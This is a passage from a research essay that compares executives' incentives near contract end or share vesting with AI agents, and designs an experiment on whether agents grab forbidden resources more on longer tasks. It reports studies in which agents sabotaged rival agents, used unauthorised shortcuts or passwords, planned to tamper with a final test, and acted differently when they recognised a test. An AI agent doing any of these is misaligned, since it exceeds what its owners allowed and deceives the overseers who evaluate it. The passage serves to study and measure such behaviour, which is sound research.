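The closest human parallel to an episode of known length is a fixed-term contract. The magazine strategy+business summarises a study of chief executives on such contracts, which controlled for their age and career path and for the firm's size, risk and investment opportunities. In a five-year contract, they spent 20% more on capital projects in the first year than in the last. Investment fell by 8% in the second-to-last year and by another 9% in the final one, which would put the final year's spending about 16% below the third year's. If all these figures describe the same spending, almost all of the decline came in the last two years.

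Managers who care about results within their contracts should show roughly this pattern. A project that returns 25% of its cost each year takes four years to pay for itself. A chief executive with five years left can show a profit on it, but one with two years left can show only a loss, even though the owners gain in either case if the project lasts ten years.

Evidence from chief executives without a fixed term is more mixed. *Executive incentives and the horizon problem* (Dechow and Sloan, 1991) is usually cited for the claim that chief executives cut research and development as they near departure. *R&D investment, Disclosure and the Horizon Problem* describes the evidence for such cuts as substantial but questions the usual explanation, that departing managers are exploiting owners who can't see what they do. Research spending is public, so owners could object. The paper also cites Cheng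 (2004) as evidence that boards adjust a chief executive's pay near retirement to prevent opportunistic cuts.

*Does Executive Compensation Affect Investment?* found that spending on research and advertising tended to be largest in executives' last years in the job. This was the opposite of its prediction that bonuses based on accounting profit would lead executives to invest less in those years, because they usually leave before many investments pay off. The growth in control that Pan and colleagues describe may explain some of this, since a chief executive's spending can keep rising with her power over the firm even as she has less time left to benefit from it.

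Tenure is also a poor test of how time horizon affects investment, because boards dismiss managers whose firms are doing badly. Such firms have less to invest, so low spending before a departure may have nothing to do with the time left. *Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2016) avoids part of this problem by studying when chief executives can sell their shares. Companies often pay chief executives partly in shares and options that become available, or *vest*, several years after the grant. A chief executive with a lot of equity about to vest has a strong interest in this quarter's share price. Because the grant was made years ago, it is unlikely to depend on this quarter's investment opportunities.

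When the amount due to vest rose by one standard deviation, growth in research and capital spending fell by an annualised 0.2% of the firm's assets, or 11% of the average ratio of investment to assets. Chief executives also sold about $140,000 more stock in the same quarter. Firms became more likely to issue good news about future earnings, and stock sales clustered just after that news.

The cuts might instead have been efficient, if chief executives otherwise invest too much, or boards might have timed vesting for quarters with few good projects. The result held when Edmans and colleagues used only grants at least two years old, which makes deliberate timing less likely. They found no improvement in costs or sales growth to suggest a general drive for efficiency. But they could observe only how much a firm invested, not how well. *The long term consequences of short term incentives* (2019)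 acknowledges the general difficulty that proving an incentive changed a decision does not prove that the decision destroyed value.

The vesting study is the most relevant of these to AI training. Vesting changes when results count toward a manager's pay but not how long the manager stays, so it is more like a change in the incentivized episode than a change in run length. Investment fell when the vesting date was near, even among managers who expected to stay.

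The pay contract may cause short-termism in a manager's last years. *CEO Horizon, Optimal Pay Duration, and the Escalation of Short‐Termism* models the best contract for owners when managers can manipulate short-term performance. The contract defers pay, but the incentives vest faster over the manager's tenure. Her pay therefore becomes very sensitive to short-term results near the end, and she manipulates them more. An agent whose entire reward comes from a test at the end of the run also has the most reason to tamper with the test shortly before it, as one agent in the July incident planned to do.

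### Managers who preferred a quiet life

If managers want to build empires, protecting them from dismissal should let them do it. *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003) tested this using laws that 30 US states passed between 1985 and 1991. The laws made hostile takeovers harder by blocking mergers and asset sales between a firm and its raider for three to five years unless the board had agreed beforehand. Managers therefore had less reason to fear losing their jobs and faced a weaker check on what they did.

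Each law applied to firms incorporated in the state, wherever their plants were. Bertrand and Mullainathan could therefore compare two plants in New York, one owned by a firm incorporated in Delaware and the other by a firm incorporated in California, before and after Delaware passed its law in 1988. Local economic conditions would affect both plants in much the same way. The study used 224,188 yearly records of manufacturing plants from 1976 to 1995.

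| Outcome | Typical level | Change after the law |
|---|---|---|
| Plants closed or sold each year | 9% | down 2.5 percentage points |
| Plants built or bought each year | nearly 7% | down 1.9 percentage points |
| Production workers' wages | $7.60 an hour | up 1.3% |
| White-collar wages in head offices and similar sites | | up about 4% |
| Staff in those offices | | up about 9% to 12% |
| Total employment in the firm's plants | | no significant change |

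Protected managers closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones. Employment in their firms' plants changed by −0.8%, with a standard error of 1.9 points, so growth of much more than 3% is unlikely. Productivity and the return on capital fell. Bertrand and Mullainathan conclude that the average manager would rather avoid difficult decisions, such as laying people off or entering a new industry, than run a larger firm. The only sign of empire-building was a larger and better-paid office staff.

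They also explain why other research had found more empire-building. Lewellen, Loderer and Rosenfeld found that, among firms that made acquisitions, the buyer's shares did worst when its managers owned little of the firm. But a sample of acquisitions contains a larger share of empire-builders than a sample of all managers. Reports of AI incidents have the same bias, because agents that stay within their tasks don't cause incidents.

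It is uncertain how much the antitakeover laws protected managers. Bertrand and Mullainathan cite Hackl and Testani, who found that takeover attempts rose about 48% less in states that passed such laws, and Comment and Schwert, who found little evidence of fewer takeovers. A later paper, *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, found that operating performance fell significantly after these laws only in industries with little competition, and that wages, input costs and overheads rose only there. This suggests that competition disciplined managers even when the threat of takeover was weak.

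### What carries over to agents

Agents should respond to remaining time at least as strongly as managers do. A departing chief executive still has a reputation to protect, and may also hold shares and need another job. Edmans and colleagues found that the link between vesting and investment was generally weaker for younger chief executives, who have more of a career left to damage. An agent in training gets no reward for what happens after the incentivized episode, so a well-trained agent would probably cut back more sharply than managers, whose investment fell 16% over the last two years of a contract.

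The same comparison suggests that agents may neglect work whose benefits come after they finish, a problem that has little to do with gathering resources. Owners lose when a manager stops investing before she leaves, because the firm continues without her. Similarly, a codebase stays in use after an agent has ported it, but an agent trained on whether the tests pass has no reason to write documentation that would save its user work for years.

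Pan and colleagues' finding that expansion gets easier with time is also relevant to agents, which pick up logins, file locations and knowledge of the system as they work. The earlier calculation put the best moment to acquire something at the start of the run, but it assumed that acquisition always takes the same amount of time. Suppose that getting some processors would take eight hours at the start of a 40-hour run, and that this time halves with every five hours of ordinary work. If the processors make the agent 25% faster, getting them at once adds nothing to the total output. Getting them after 12 hours adds about 5.1 hours' worth of work, after 30 hours 2.3, and after 38 hours 0.4. An agent that acquired resources when the gain was largest would therefore do so mostly in the middle of a long run, so a lack of acquisition in the first hours would be weak evidence of restraint.

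The motives Jensen gives managers for growing their firms apply poorly to agents. Agents have no salary that rises with sales and no deputies to promote, and training doesn't reward size itself unless the score counts the resources they hold. Agents in the RSI Arena experiment left GPU-hours unused, whereas Jensen would expect a manager to find a use for them. A shortage of money for model calls may explain this, though.

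The finding that protected managers prefer a quiet life also transfers poorly to agents. Closing a plant means an unpleasant year for a manager, and if nobody can dismiss her, she may decide against it. An extra hundred steps use only an agent's time and budget, which matter to its training only as far as they affect the reward. Training also constantly compares attempts with one another, which makes it more like the competitive industries, where protection from takeover made no significant difference. Developers should therefore not infer from protected managers that an agent would do less if it were watched less closely.

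Managers also learn differently from trained agents. Most run one or two firms, so they have to reason about what an investment will return or copy what others have done. The agent in *Explore More, Drift Less* learned from about 259,000 attempts, and training on that scale can instil a habit whose benefit is too small for any manager to notice. The evidence from managers is more informative about an agent in a run much longer than its training episodes, because that agent has to judge for itself whether preparation is worthwhile.

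Managers can influence their own horizons by retiring early or making themselves hard to replace. But someone else sets the time limit for most AI agents, and a developer can assign those limits at random. Random assignment removes the main difficulty in studies of tenure, which is that a manager's long stay may result from good performance or from power over the board.

By analogy with managers, an agent with a known deadline should put more into preparation when the deadline is distant and less as it approaches. The direction of this effect is fairly credible, but the percentages measured for managers can't be applied to agents. Managers and agents share the incentive behind the effect, and the studies of fixed-term contracts and of vesting both support its direction.

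Nearly all of this evidence also concerns managers who had the authority to spend their firm's money. Even the oil companies' worst purchases were legal and public. The equivalent for an agent is investing, however wastefully, within the limits its owner set, so the studies provide little evidence about whether an agent with a week to work would use another team's password.

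## How to test whether resource gathering rises with task length

A good test needs randomly assigned deadlines and an environment where the team knows in advance how long an episode must be for a particular acquisition to raise the score. If agents gather resources because doing so raises the score, their behaviour should change at that length. Such a change is much less likely to occur by accident than a general upward trend.

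### An environment with a known break-even length

Suppose an agent cleans one data file per step of work. Using another team's machine would raise its rate to 1.25 files per step, but a policy file reserves that machine for its owners. Finding the login and moving the work across take 10 steps in one version of the sandbox and 40 in another. The agent would clean more files by using the machine only in episodes longer than 50 steps in the first version and 200 in the second, according to the break-even formula.

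The team runs both versions with limits of 25, 100 and 400 steps, and tells the agent its limit. In half of the runs the objective is open-ended, and the score is the number of files the agent cleans. In the other half the deliverable is fixed, and the agent passes if it cleans half as many files as it has steps, which it can do without the extra machine. The chance that a check catches the agent is either 0 or 25%, and a caught agent scores zero. Crossing three lengths, two objectives, two prices and two detection rates gives 24 conditions. The table shows how much using the machine from the start would change the expected score.

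| Objective, price and chance of being caught | 25 steps | 100 steps | 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, 10 steps, never | −25% | +12.5% | +22% |
| Open-ended, 40 steps, never | −100% | −25% | +12.5% |
| Open-ended, 10 steps, 25% | −44% | −16% | −9% |
| Open-ended, 40 steps, 25% | −100% | −44% | −16% |
| Fixed deliverable, any price or chance | no gain | no gain | no gain |

Taking the machine gives a 12.5% gain both in a 100-step run at the lower price and in a 400-step run at the higher price. An agent that responds to payoff should take it about equally often in both, while an agent that simply takes more in longer runs should take it more often in the 400-step run.

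Real agents waste steps, so the team should check these figures before the main test. It can tell some copies to get the machine immediately and others never to use it, then compare their scores at each task length. If the first group starts to score higher only at 80 steps, the break-even length for that model is 80.

How much the agent knows about the machine also matters. In *Permitted but Unauthorized*, Kanchi (2026) had pairs of agents prepare competing software releases on a shared system, where each could sabotage the other's. The experiment varied whether the agents competed for reward, whether their list of options included the sabotage, and whether the list stated its payoff. Three models each did 52 runs under each of the eight combinations. No agent sabotaged the other when the list left the action out, even though the tool was available. When the agents competed and the list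 included sabotage without its payoff, it occurred in 6 of GLM-5's runs, 20 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 3 of DeepSeek V3.2's. Stating the payoff raised these counts to 18, 52 and 48.

If the machine is too obscure, agents may ignore it at every task length, and if the documents advertise it, every agent may take it. In either case, the test can't show whether length matters. The team has to adjust the sandbox until the rate at which agents take the machine falls somewhere in between, which risks what Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) call circular analysis in *Propensity Inference*. If the team adjusts the 400-step version until agents misbehave and then shortens it, the rate will probably fall by regression to the mean, even if length has no effect. Järviniemi and colleagues avoided this by testing their adjustments on randomly chosen conditions and models.

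The team also needs two control versions of the sandbox, one in which the other team's machine is no faster and one in which its owners let the agent use it. *Instrumental Choices* includes both controls. It tested ten models on seven short office and engineering tasks in eight variants, three times each. Agents took a forbidden or questionable shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Where the rules permitted the shortcut, agents took it 7.6 percentage points more often when it was useful than when it was useless. Blocking the official route raised the rate from 4 to 37 runs out of 210, while describing the task as critical did not change it. Agents in these tasks thus responded to what a shortcut would achieve. Järviniemi and colleagues, however, found that whether an unsanctioned action would work had only small effects, and they suspect that their models may not have noticed the difference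 because the scenarios conveyed it subtly.

### What to record

The main outcome is the share of runs in which the agent tries to get the machine. It includes failed attempts because the 40-step version gives the agent more ways to fail.

The time of the first attempt shows whether the agent takes the remaining steps into account. At the lower price, an agent that responds to payoff should never start with fewer than 50 steps left. Survival analysis can include runs without an attempt by treating them as runs in which the agent had not yet tried by the end.

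An agent that gathers resources efficiently should spend 10% of its steps doing so in both conditions with a 12.5% gain. A much larger share would suggest that gathering has displaced work on the task.

Finally, the team can offer more machines than the job can use and record how many the agent holds at the end. If only output counts, extra machines are worth nothing by then. *Theory of Scene* (2026) makes a similar point about a simulated fishery that agents shared for 120 rounds. When the final round is known, catching all the remaining fish at the end is the best move, but doing so halfway through collapses the fishery. The team therefore has to judge what an agent holds against the number of steps left.

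### Separating length from what comes with it

Longer tasks are usually harder, and an agent in trouble may look for outside help. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents that do well on short and medium tasks often break down on long ones with many interdependent actions. In the file-cleaning task each file is independent, so step 300 is no harder than step 3. The team can also limit the comparison to the first 25 steps of every run, when all the agents have identical work and only the stated deadline differs.

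Longer runs also give the agent more chances to acquire something, so it would do so in a larger share of them even if its tendency stayed the same. The team should therefore compare rates per step. If the agent learns of the machine only by opening certain files, the rate per opening is a better measure.

A long run can also fill the context window, so the agent may lose track of the policy file. The survey by Chen and colleagues distinguishes the number of steps a task requires, the amount of text a model can attend to at once, and what a system remembers between steps. These can vary independently, so the team can pad short runs with irrelevant text to the length of the 400-step runs, or repeat the policy at fixed intervals in every run. Padding may itself change behaviour. In the experiments by Järviniemi and colleagues, irrelevant material increased unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's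 models, reduced it in Meta's and made almost no difference in Google's, so results from padded runs need a separate analysis for each model.

Agents also differ in when they stop. *UltraHorizon* (2025), a benchmark of long exploration tasks, found that some models submitted their answers too early and others too late, so it added a setting with a fixed number of steps. Taking notes, checking the current state and running Python did not count toward that limit. In the file-cleaning test every action has to count, because if searching didn't use up steps, getting the machine would use almost none.

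### How many runs

To tell two rates p₁ and p₂ apart with 80% power, at the usual 5% significance level, the team needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs in each condition. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. For an acquisition rate of 10% against 15%, this gives 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1275)/0.0025, or about 680.

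| Rates to tell apart | Runs in each condition |
|---|---|
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 5% and 10% | 430 |
| 10% and 15% | 680 |
| 10% and 30% | 60 |

Kanchi's 52 runs per condition were enough to detect the effect of stating the payoff, but not smaller effects. For example, the difference between six sabotaged runs in one condition and none in another was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.054).

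With 680 runs in each of 24 conditions, the design takes 16,320 runs and 2.9 million steps. At a hypothetical price of one cent per step, it would cost about $29,000, three quarters of it for the 400-step runs. Stopping every run after 25 steps, without changing the deadlines the agents see, would cut the cost to about $4,100. But the team would miss agents that acquire resources in the middle of a run and learn nothing about the surplus at the end.

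The formula also assumes independent runs. Three of the seven tasks in *Instrumental Choices* produced 85% of the shortcuts, so 680 runs in one sandbox would mostly show how agents behave in that sandbox. Building 34 sandboxes and running each one 20 times in every condition would be better.

### Existing models, trained models and longer tests

| Version | What it can show | Cost | Main weakness |
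|---|---|---|---|
| Test existing models | Whether present agents respond to a deadline as payoff predicts | Thousands of runs | It does not show what caused the behaviour |
| Train small models at different episode lengths | Whether longer episodes teach agents to gather resources | Dozens of training runs | Training may fail at long lengths |
| Train on short episodes, test on long ones | Whether a learned strategy or restraint carries over | Little extra, if the team reuses the short-trained copies | An agent that can't do the long task may hide the behaviour |

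Testing existing models is the easiest version of the experiment and gives the most evidence about systems that people use. But their developers have not published the lengths of their training episodes, so if the models gather more resources on longer tasks, the cause could be reasoning about the deadline, habits from training, or both. If gathering does not rise, the test would still not show what models would learn from training on longer episodes.

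Training small models tests the claim directly. Each trained copy counts as one data point, since thousands of runs by the same copy only measure that copy more exactly. If copies trained in the same way differ in their acquisition rates by a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, detecting a 15-point difference between two lengths takes seven or eight copies at each length. Training eight copies at each of three lengths, with as many attempts per copy as the agent in *Explore More, Drift Less* had, would take about 1.1 billion steps, nearly 400 times as many as testing existing models. A first experiment could use far less compute by training simple agents to collect coins in a grid, as Thornley and colleagues did, and adding a square that uses up several moves and makes later coins worth more.

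Equal training is hard to define when episodes differ in length. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), the same 800 examples of actions made up 200 four-step tasks but only 50 sixteen-step ones. A million steps make 40,000 episodes of 25 steps but only 2,500 episodes of 400. If the team matches steps, copies of the model in the long condition receive fewer rewards, and if it matches episodes, they get more practice at cleaning files. Running the experiment both ways would show whether the choice matters. The untrained model also has to take the machine occasionally in every condition, or training will have nothing to reinforce.

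For the third version, the team could train copies on 25-step and 100-step episodes and test them on 400 steps. At the higher price, using the machine never improves the score during training but raises it by 12.5% in the test. If copies use the machine only in the test, they must have worked out the benefit or carried over a general rule about time. If they never use it, they may have learned to avoid it, which would be some evidence that training on short episodes makes agents more restrained in long runs.

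### Models that recognise a test

A login in an easily found file can look staged, and a model has more time to notice this in a 400-step run than in a 25-step one. If models recognise the test more often in long runs and behave better when they do, the test could miss a real rise in resource gathering with task length.

Researchers can count a model's suspicion that it is being tested only when the model expresses it. *Instrumental Choices* found clear signs of test awareness in 11 of its 1,680 transcripts, and in ten of these the agent did not take the shortcut. Järviniemi and colleagues found the highest rates of awareness in the most recent Claude models they studied, and details of the scenario changed those rates in unexpected ways. The team should therefore report expressed awareness for each task length and repeat the analysis without the runs that contain it. It could also give another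 model the opening of each run, with the deadline removed, and ask whether the run looks like a test.

Whether a model recognizes the sandbox as a test matters less when the team trains the models itself. The sandbox is then the real source of reward, and the experiment measures what the models learn from it.

### Studies that varied length

The closest published experiment to the training version is in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026). Its tasks had identical decision rules and reasoning and differed only in the number of actions needed for success. Longer sequences alone made training severely unstable, because agents had trouble exploring and it was hard to credit the right steps.

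*On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports that agents did better on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation when given subgoals that divided up the task and actions that bundled several steps together. With these changes, agents trained on shorter tasks could often do longer ones without more training. If developers bundle steps, a resource acquisition that takes 40 steps could become one or two actions, which would make it easier for training to reinforce. But Kim and colleagues measured performance, not resource gathering, and some of their tasks, such as Sudoku, contain no resources to gather.

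| Study | Length varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Number of actions needed, in training and testing | Longer sequences destabilised training |
| *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* | Trained on 4 steps, tested on 4, 8 and 16 | Success of 100%, 25% and 0% |
| *Tape* (2026) | Trained on 32 steps, tested on 64 | Success fell by about 5% with familiar rules and 14% with new ones |
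| *Elastic Horizon* (2026) | Fixed limit of 50 turns in training | Helped on tasks across several apps, but destabilised training on a function-calling benchmark |

These studies disagree about whether ability carries over to longer tasks. The model in *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* was trained to imitate correct examples of four-step tasks and failed completely at 16 steps, while many of Kim and colleagues' agents coped with longer tasks. Training directly at 8 and 16 steps produced high success at those lengths, so the longer tasks were learnable. The study did not separate the number of steps from the growing amount of material the agent had to keep track of, which is the context-window problem again. The agents in *Tape*, which are much simpler than language models, succeeded less than 9% of the time even at the length they trained on.

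All of these results concern success or the stability of training, and none measures what agents gathered along the way. That measurement is also missing from the work on web agents by Shen and colleagues, who gradually raised the step limit in training; the shortened CEO-Bench simulation of Chen and colleagues, which reported final cash; and the Infrathon comparison of short and long research runs. Kanchi's experiment and *Instrumental Choices* measured unauthorised actions but did not vary length. *Instrumental Choices* lists longer time horizons as a priority for future work.

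### Results for and against the hypothesis

The payoff argument predicts that, with an open-ended score and no checks, copies trained on 100-step episodes will take the machine more often at the lower price than at the higher one. At the higher price, the rate should rise as episodes lengthen from 100 to 400 steps. It should stay low if the deliverable is fixed, if there is a 25% chance of being caught, or if the machine is no faster. If existing models also show this pattern, some of today's agents already adjust how much they take to the time available.

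If resource gathering also rises with task length when the deliverable is fixed or the machine is useless, the result would count against the hypothesis, even if the rise were large. Forgetting the policy, drifting off the task or a fixed habit would explain the rise better. A constant rate of gathering per step across task lengths would also count against the hypothesis.

A flat rate near zero in the trained copies would be strong evidence against the hypothesis at these lengths if copies instructed to use the machine gained the predicted 22% and untrained copies had sometimes tried it. Otherwise, the trained copies may never have discovered the machine. If 680 independent runs produce no attempts, the true rate is probably below 0.4%, but a rate just under that would still give a developer thousands of attempts in a million runs.

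The results could also depend on whether the machine's owners give permission. If the copies take the machine only when its owners allow it, they have learned to invest within the rules. If they also take it without permission, and only past the break-even length, training on long tasks has produced acquisitive behaviour.
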